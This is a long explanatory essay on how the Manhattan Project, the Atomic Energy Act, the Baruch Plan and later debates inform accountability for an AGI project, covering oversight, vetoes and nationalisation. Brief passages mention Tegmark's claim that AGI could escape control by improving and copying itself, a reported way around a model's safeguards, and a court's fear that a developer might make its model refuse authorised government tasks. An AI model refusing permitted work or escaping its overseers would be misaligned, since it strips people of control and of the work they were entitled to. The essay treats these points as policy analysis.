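# What the Manhattan Project, the Atomic Energy Act, the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and CERN can teach about making an AGI project accountable

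## Why do writers on AGI turn to these precedents?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though writers differ on how capable it must be. Private companies lead the work today, but since 2024 official advisers, company heads and critics of the companies have argued over whether governments should take it over, buy a stake in it or regulate it. Many of them draw on history, especially the years after 1942, when the United States built the atomic bomb and then had to decide who would control it.

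An AGI project here means an organised effort to build AGI, run or overseen by one government (a national project) or several (an international one). The practical question about any such project is who could inspect it, stop it or replace its leaders.

Those powers together make up accountability: the leaders of a project are accountable if they have to report to someone who can get the facts, judge them, and then block, punish or replace those in charge. Information alone falls short of this. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the point with banks, whose examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An inspector without that backing may learn a great deal and still be unable to change anything. It helps, then, to split accountability into four tests:

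- Who is informed? This covers which outsiders learn what the project is doing, how soon, and whether they can check what its leaders tell them.
- Who decides? Someone sets the goals and the budget, appoints and dismisses the leaders, and orders the use or release of what they build.
- Who can block? A member or official may be able to stop a decision alone, which is a veto, or only together with others.
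- Who can change the rules? Someone can amend the law, treaty or charter that hands out the other three powers.

The last test matters because founders write a project's rules before anyone knows what it will produce, and somebody may have to rewrite them quickly.

Five precedents come up most often in this debate:

- The Manhattan Project (1942–1946) was the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs.
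- The Atomic Energy Act (1946) was the American law that moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission.
- The Baruch Plan (1946) was an unsuccessful American proposal to the United Nations for an international authority over atomic energy.
- CERN (1954) is a laboratory for particle physics near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together.
- Intelsat (1964, with permanent terms from 1973) was an international organisation that owned a global system of communications satellites and gave its members votes of different weight.

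### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made AGI the top recommendation of its annual report. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multi-year contracts, and the secretary of defense would make the work a national priority. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and beat the sharpest minds at every task. Commissioner Michael Kuiken justified the haste at a hearing by saying that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first.

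Here the Manhattan Project is a model of speed, money and national purpose. In the newspaper's account, the recommendation names no outside inspector for the new programme and nobody who could halt it.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, objected to the race itself, calling it "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He argued that a system better than people at all mental work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very fast. He also said that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it human goals reliably, and that a race leaves no time to find out and rewards whoever hands decisions to the machine soonest. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, medicine and defence instead of AGI.

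Kuiken's case depends on the assumption that the first country to build AGI would control it, which Tegmark denies. But Tegmark goes too far in presenting his denial as scientific consensus. He cites a warning about extinction signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, but people can agree that AI poses a grave danger without agreeing that nobody can control it. One signatory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, still holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is possible to build AI safely. If Tegmark is right, the power to block matters more than the other three tests, and someone has to use it before the system exists.

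### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

By 2026 the debate had turned from starting a new project to taking control of existing companies. Much of the controversy came from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two had signed a $200 million agreement in July 2025, but talks on how the military could use Claude then failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

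In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

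Neither ruling settles who may set limits on a model that the state has come to depend on. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review analysis from about June 2026, treats that as the real subject of the nationalisation debate. It argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures the decisions that matter, such as who holds a model, who gets access to it and who may release it. It predicts that Washington would move in stages, first requiring reports and tests, then demanding a say over some releases, and then drawing the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The government would seize the companies only if all that failed, or in a crisis.

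The same analysis describes an episode that fits the four tests closely. The government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Companies, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision together, and the author could not say who had the authority to make it. An executive order of June 2026 did not fill this gap. It lets companies voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a model before release, and it rejects licensing.

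Others want government ownership. In June Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it. Adam Thierer also argues from history, but against state control, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership, always on the same grounds of safety, security or jobs. That pattern is a fair reason to distrust such calls, though it doesn't show that the grounds are weak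 this time.

Public ownership would change who decides, but it would not by itself let outsiders see what the new owner was doing or give them the power to stop it. Holding the company accountable may even become harder, since the government is the main outside check on a private company, and a government-owned company would need a different one.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight among its controls. More people may be informed as a result, but the companies still make the decisions, and the accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

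Amodei set out his own alternative in an essay dated 30 November (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). It would keep the laboratories private and put them under federal law. The proposal has five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules to pace the most advanced development as a whole. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In June he had written that authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

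There are two obvious complaints about this plan. Karpf doubts that anyone can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries have not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. This complaint is weaker against binding law than against voluntary monitoring, provided that someone other than the companies writes the law. The second complaint is about consent. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, answers that no one voted for AGI. That would apply just as well to a government project that nobody had voted for. In early December 2026 the plan was still an outline. Terry reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic, and a new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, takes over in January.

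### What a single precedent can establish

People who bring the Manhattan Project or CERN into this argument may want to prove that something is possible, show how a mechanism works, or give a warning. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers four other technologies and contains a good example of each purpose.

A single precedent can prove that something is possible. In the early 1970s biologists worried that microbes with recombined DNA might cause cancer, and they called for a voluntary worldwide halt to certain experiments. Laboratories everywhere observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in 1975. This shows that scientists can stop experiments worldwide without a treaty, but not how often they will. When scientists later called for a moratorium on editing the genes of human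 embryos, a researcher in China went ahead anyway and in 2018 announced the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer points to differences that may explain the different outcome: more people had a stake in the later dispute, more money was involved, and the disagreement was about ethics as well as safety.

A precedent can also show how a mechanism works, if the records are detailed enough to tell who had to agree to what. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that sets technical standards for the internet, once refused an American government request to alter its protocols so that officials could get lawful access to communications. A private body could therefore block a government request in practice, but one refusal is not enough to tell how much that power mattered. The government could also regulate the physical equipment that the internet runs on, and it might have pushed harder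 if it had had fewer options.

The third use of precedents is as a warning. Vermeer's example is encryption, the scrambling of messages to keep them secret. For roughly two decades the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, but determined buyers got them anyway. American software firms probably lost business to foreign rivals, and the deliberately weakened versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. A failure like this shows that a policy can end badly, but not that it always will, and it is a poor guide to what went wrong. Vermeer blames both the difficulty of controlling software and the collapse of agreement between government and industry, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

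Vermeer mainly wanted to work out when each technology is a fair comparison for AI, and the study sorts the technologies by a few traits. In the table, "dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military applications.

| Technology | Poses a danger | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to enter | Has equipment or materials to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
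| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No (as of 1975) | No | Yes |

The choice of analogy depends on how AI turns out. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most of the work to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. The choice is harder if AI is dangerous and almost anyone can build it. In that case, Vermeer prefers the way scientists and public bodies worked out shared rules for genetic engineering, and advises caution about controls like those on encryption. The study concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them".

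The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 tried to keep atomic knowledge in American hands, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Vermeer suspects that a monopoly on advanced AI would be just as unrealistic. Vermeer also finds that nuclear controls came to rely on things inspectors can count, such as fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, whereas the end products of AI work are files. Much of the nuclear model does not carry over unless inspectors can track specialised computers as they tracked uranium.

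Vermeer's 2024 judgement that the catastrophic scenarios for AI were too vague to hold a consensus together is now dated. By mid-2026, according to the Cairo Review, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the general public because of what it could do in cyberattacks, a much more specific danger. The study is also about governing a technology that many people use, rather than an AGI project. It does not examine the Baruch Plan, Intelsat or CERN, and it contains little on who can dismiss the director of a single powerful project.

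Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, warns that history "offers lessons, but does not provide blueprints" in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an article published by a research centre at RWTH Aachen University. Her example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate that OpenAI's Sam Altman cited to the US Senate in 2023 as a precedent for AI. Röhrlich finds it too simple to say, as the familiar story does, that Hiroshima shocked world leaders into stopping the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved thought they could not prevent the spread at all, and the agency opened only in 1957, twelve years after the war. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order on American terms.

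She is just as wary of the standard objection to the analogy, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line ran. Governments negotiated the line, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. Anyone who borrows a voting rule or an inspection clause from the 1940s or the 1960s is therefore taking one part of a bargain, and needs to say who would accept the rest of it now.

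## Did civilian control make the American atomic programme accountable?

Civilian control made the American atomic programme only partly accountable. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the programme away from the Army. It also gave a small group of legislators far more information and power than anyone in Congress had held during the war. Most other members of Congress still knew very little, and the small group became some of the programme's keenest supporters.

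### Secrecy during the war

At first the Manhattan Project ran on money Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' budget. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was moving faster, so they asked congressional leaders for $800 million and for help in hiding it. The leaders put the money under "expediting production" in a military spending bill, and neither chamber debated it. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says only seven or eight legislators knew. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) instead describes an informal group of four committee chairmen who approved the hidden requests.

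A larger number of members knew only that the Army was spending a great deal on something secret. In his February 1945 *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described how he had dealt with some of them. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project was most important to winning the war and had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. By then the sites employed about 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents.

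Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, wanted to inspect the project himself. Patterson had talked him out of a visit a year earlier, but now Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that he didn't know the nature of the project either, and recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually toured the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether it needed more money, though Edmondson doubts some of Groves's stories.

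Congress could have blocked the project by refusing to fund it, but hardly anyone there knew enough to try. As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee investigating wartime waste, and the War Department refused its request to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington. Truman became vice president without learning about the bomb. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after Roosevelt's death had made him president. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the briefing included a 23-page memo from Groves and lasted no more than 45 minutes. Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have taken in so much so quickly.

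Wellerstein also finds it unclear whether Truman understood that the military would drop two bombs in quick succession. On 10 August, the day after the second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote on a memo about the next bomb that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that afternoon that he had ordered a stop. The president could therefore halt the bombing, but the written requirement for his approval came only after the attacks on two cities.

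### The fight over the 1946 Act

In October 1945, Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted for peacetime and Truman supported. It would have set up a powerful commission to control all sources of atomic energy and carry out the research, with the armed forces in a strong position. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. But many of the project's other scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected, and a new scientists' movement argued that the bill gave the military too much power over the technology's future.

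The White House also worried that the bill severely limited the president's power to dismiss the commission's administrator and members. Truman privately withdrew his endorsement. In December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who chaired a special committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill. It created a civilian commission whose members the president could remove, and a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. McMahon wanted Congress to be able to "alter its powers and structure when necessary".

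The scientists got their civilian commission but not the openness many of them wanted. McMahon's first version strongly emphasised research and the free exchange of results, but late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members also disliked the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without them. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

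### What the Act changed

The Act gave the president and the new Atomic Energy Commission the power to make decisions about the atomic programme. The president appointed the commission's five members with the Senate's approval and could dismiss them. The commission owned all fissionable material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it.

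The president also decided how many weapons the commission would make and when to hand them to the armed forces. The Act did not cover the use of the weapons. Under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the bombs too early. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards the armed forces held nearly all the weapons. They still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use one, so civilian control of the bomb came to depend largely on one elected official.

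Information about the programme reached only a few people. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power. This information was secret unless the commission decided that it was safe to publish. The main outside body with a right to it was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. Senator Stuart Symington served for eighteen years on the committee that oversaw the armed forces, but he learned how many atomic weapons they had, and where, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

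The committee could also block decisions. Its Senate members held the hearings on the president's nominees to the commission. From 1951, if the commission planned to share restricted data with another country, it had to submit the plan to the committee and wait thirty days, which gave Congress time to stop it. Later laws extended this procedure to other decisions. In 1954 Congress began to require the committee's approval for new construction, and it extended this requirement to the commission's whole programme by 1963.

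The Joint Committee had even more power to change the rules. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which sent identical reports to both chambers. If the chambers disagreed, members of the same committee negotiated the compromise. The Congressional Research Service notes that it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to write legislation. The programme was now accountable, by all four tests, to the president and eighteen legislators, but voters could hold them to account only for what the public was allowed to know.

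### Britain loses access, and the commission loses its job

Britain had worked on the bomb as a partner, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 and 1944 that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both countries ended it. The 1946 Act ended that cooperation anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, treats this as evidence that such promises are worth little, and notes that Britain then had to recreate the technology at great expense. The promises were also secret, so few of the legislators who voted for the Act could have taken them into account, which probably made the breach easier. An ally that joined an American AGI project on a president's promise would face the same risk.

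In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build and run reactors under the commission's supervision. The commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics came to see this as a conflict of interest, especially once commercial reactors began to supply electricity. In 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the commission and split its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate agency for energy research.

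That separation has not been secure. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 put the regulator's rule-making under White House review and required it to shorten its licensing timelines. A regulator can therefore lose much of its independence without Congress passing a new law.

### Three lessons for AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies on the bomb precedent in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful military weapon at first, and he thinks it reckless to leave such a weapon to company heads or nonprofit boards. He argues that courts, elections, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders at least restrain government power, and that these checks have lasted for centuries. AI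 companies' special governance structures, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He suggests that the companies could work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, and doesn't insist on outright nationalisation.

This is a good argument against giving one executive unchecked control of a decisive weapon, but a weaker one for a secret government project, since the institutions Aschenbrenner trusts did little to restrain the Manhattan Project. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he advises against keeping Congress uninformed again and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. Bostrom raises the harder problem that AGI could automate policing, intelligence analysis and military work. Officers whose jobs had been automated could no longer refuse illegal orders.

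In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic prefer the 1954 law to the wartime project. They credit the law with letting companies commercialise nuclear technology under one federal regulator, and they want similarly clear federal rules for AI. But Congress abolished that regulator twenty years later because it also promoted the industry. An article in The Spectator Australia uses the same history to argue against giving one agency charge of all AI, and one in The Hill uses it to argue against nationalisation. The 1954 law can support a case for private development under federal rules, but anyone who copies it should keep the regulator separate from the officials who want the industry to grow.

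In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) reject the Manhattan Project as a model altogether and propose something like the Apollo moon programme instead. They are responding to the 2024 commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Both projects cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which would be some $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They think AGI will be useful across the whole economy, so the country that spreads it best will gain more than the one that invents it first. They also fear that secrecy would destroy public trust and provoke a military race with China.

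Chessen and Martell's proposal would let more people know what the project was doing. It also separates civilian control from openness, which are easy to confuse. The Atomic Energy Commission was civilian but still highly secret. But Chessen and Martell say little about who could stop an Apollo-style programme, and they want its most expensive models protected from theft as critical national assets, so the most dangerous part of the work might stay secret anyway. Apollo was also part of a race with the Soviet Union, so a peaceful image may not do much to calm a rival.

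### Shareholders instead of voters

Bostrom's proposal departs furthest from the wartime model. The secrecy of the Manhattan Project makes him doubt that a nationalised AGI project would stay under democratic control. Under his alternative, open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies and could block unsafe products, but it would promise not to seize the companies.

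He supports this with a comparison of inequality. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly people share something, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. It is calculated from a curve showing the share of the total held by the 10% of people with the least, the 20% with the least, and so on up to everyone. If B is the area under that curve, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

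If Americans, who are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, owned an AGI project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rise in a straight line. B would be a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.042, or 0.021, so the coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.021, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. His estimate is rough, since he took the figure for all wealth, 0.89, and raised it because shares are more concentrated.

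On this measure, open investment is slightly more equal than American ownership, but it is less equal if we measure how much the top one percent of owners would hold. If Americans shared a project equally, any one percent of the world's people could hold at most about 24 percent of it. The richest one percent own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger fraction of its company shares. Open investment would therefore spread ownership across more countries but give the very rich a larger part of the total.

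Votes could be even more concentrated than profits. Bostrom illustrates the plan with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the founders might get the most powerful class. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, the holders of that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes. But he says that the numbers are only an illustration and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely.

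Shareholding is therefore a reasonable proxy for who gets the profits, but a poor one for who has a political voice. Citizens have one vote each regardless of wealth, while someone who loses a job to AGI and owns no shares has no vote in the company. Bostrom acknowledges the inequity but argues that people in poor countries would have even less say in the realistic alternative, a purely American project, and that their governments or charities could buy shares for them. That is a fair reply for foreigners, but an American who owns no shares would lose the claim to an equal say that public ownership is supposed to provide.

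Bostrom's legal argument also has a gap. He thinks investors would be safer than Britain was, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. But compensation would not restore investors' control of the company. In one of his own examples, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980 for land that the United States had taken from them a century earlier, and they have refused the money because they want the land. Bostrom does suggest protecting control directly by giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that enough of them together could shut down the company's data centres, but the US government would have to agree to this before it knew how valuable the company would become.

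### Can legislators oversee a secret programme without being captured by it?

Capture means that overseers come to serve the interests they are supposed to check. The Joint Committee's record on this is mixed, but it was willing to confront officials. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, kept some information from the committee, arguing that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. The members fought him bitterly, and in 1958 he declined another term. They approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

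But the committee generally wanted the programme it oversaw to expand. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, saw its essence as a "positive sense of mission". From late 1949 it urged a more cautious commission to expand its programmes, and one observer credits it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. It also defended the commission's budget against other members of Congress. Symington was shocked by how closely its staff worked with the Pentagon, and above all by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was promoting nuclear submarines. This differed from ordinary capture, in which an agency wins over its overseers, because the committee was often keener on expansion than the commission was.

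Secrecy made this hard to correct. Most legislators knew too little to object, so they nearly always followed the committee when it was united. The public heard little debate because the committee and the executive settled many important questions in private. The committee's members also had no term limits and could keep their seats on other committees, so few left.

The challenge to the committee came mainly from people without access to secret information. By the 1970s groups worried about reactor safety were attacking its policies, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause portrayed it as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee the following year. Those critics were concerned with civilian power stations, which people could see and live beside. Critics of a secret AGI project might have much less evidence to draw on.

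Copying the committee's legal powers would not solve the problem. The committee had relied on a way of cancelling executive decisions that the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983. Both congressional intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, yet the 9/11 Commission still called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional". The commission suggested the Joint Committee as a model for reform, but the Senate did not include the idea in its 2004 reforms.

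A second group of legislators, with equal access to restricted data and no mission to promote the technology, might do better. The House Appropriations Committee came closest to that role. It controlled the money, regarded the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer" and often resisted it, but it lacked the Joint Committee's access to restricted data. No committee combined full access with independence from the programme, so we cannot know from the atomic record whether such legislators would stay sceptical.

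## Why did the Baruch Plan fail, and what does that show about an international AGI authority?

In early 1946, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy at home, the State Department was working on a plan to put the most dangerous parts of it under an international authority. The United States took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, and by the end of the year the talks had failed. The most likely reason is that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could accept the risks of the transition to international control. Better drafting or more sincere negotiators probably wouldn't have changed that.

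### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. The committee gave the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants began with the popular idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

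Their main reason was that atomic power and bombs require the same work for much of the way. A country could do most of the work for a bomb legally and then break its promise. Its rivals would know this, and their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

Inspectors would also know less than the people they were inspecting, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. One plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that talented people would want the job, and they expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as people in other countries would.

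They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into dangerous material, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because any dangerous plant that the Authority didn't run would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority's own research would keep its staff as well informed as anyone trying to cheat.

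The plan also relied on uranium being indispensable for atomic energy, which meant there was a specific material to control. The consultants hoped to "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this isn't technically possible.

### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch didn't want to just deliver somebody else's report. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but wanted it to interfere as little as possible with private business. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he shifted mining and refining back towards private industry.

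Baruch's most controversial change concerned punishment for five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the Authority's plants and deliberate interference with its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action against an offender. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in these cases because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He left the nations to decide the penalties.

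The order of steps favoured the United States. The United States would first share only what other countries needed to understand the proposal. Once they had ratified a treaty, the Authority would start to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control, and the United States would hand over its activities in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system, including the punishments, was working, and Baruch gave no date for this.

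The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order, putting disarmament before compliance measures. On 19 June he presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946), which would have banned atomic weapons outright. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only then would they consider how to ensure compliance, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Two committees under the Security Council would handle information exchange and compliance, and the veto would remain.

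Gromyko's draft left each country to punish violators under its own law. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he said in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that no inspection could guarantee peace. The Dutch delegate responded by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so Gromyko was asking it to disarm before it knew whether anyone else was building them.

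### How the talks ended

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve countries, adopted a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Popular accounts often confuse this vote with others. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but Kihss (1946), in a newspaper report written that day, makes clear that it was the commission's. Kihss also reports that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the day-to-day work of inspection but objected to losing the veto over punishment.

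The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. The Council didn't adopt the plan and asked for a second report in March 1947, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center). By May 1948 the commission was reporting "an impasse" in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948).

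The Soviet Union formally vetoed an American resolution on 22 June 1948. The Security Council had voted nine to two in favour, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against, according to a State Department record. The Council then passed a Canadian resolution that only sent the commission's reports to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Security Council resolution 52 (1948) [on international control of atomic energy]* (1948) covers only this later vote, so it lists two abstentions and no veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly created a new Disarmament Commission in January 1952, according to an American government chronology published by ICAAD.

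### To whom would the Authority have answered?

The consultants gave less attention to this question than to uranium. In its chapter on organisation, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says every nation should know at all times what the Authority is doing. It suggests that a UN body, "perhaps the Security Council itself", oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. It doesn't settle who would appoint or dismiss the Authority's leaders, or who could redraw the line between dangerous and safe activities as the science changed. That line would determine how much power the Authority had.

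Baruch's rule on punishment would have made states accountable to the Authority without giving them a way to hold it accountable in return. If the Security Council had overseen the Authority under its usual rules, any great power could have used its veto to protect the Authority's leaders from discipline. If a majority had been enough, the United States and its friends would usually have had one, as the ten votes in December suggested. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, thought any such organisation would probably be American in reality.

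The consultants planned for the Authority's collapse. They wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized the ones on its territory, the others would have their own. They thought the country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. They admitted that a UN guard could be little more than a token, so the real protection was a balance of power between the host countries.

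### Who or what was to blame?

One explanation for the plan's failure is Soviet refusal. From August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

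Stalin's refusal made military sense. American planners had trouble choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and inspectors would have shown them where the atomic sites were. Some Americans openly favoured attacking those sites. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its atomic facilities.

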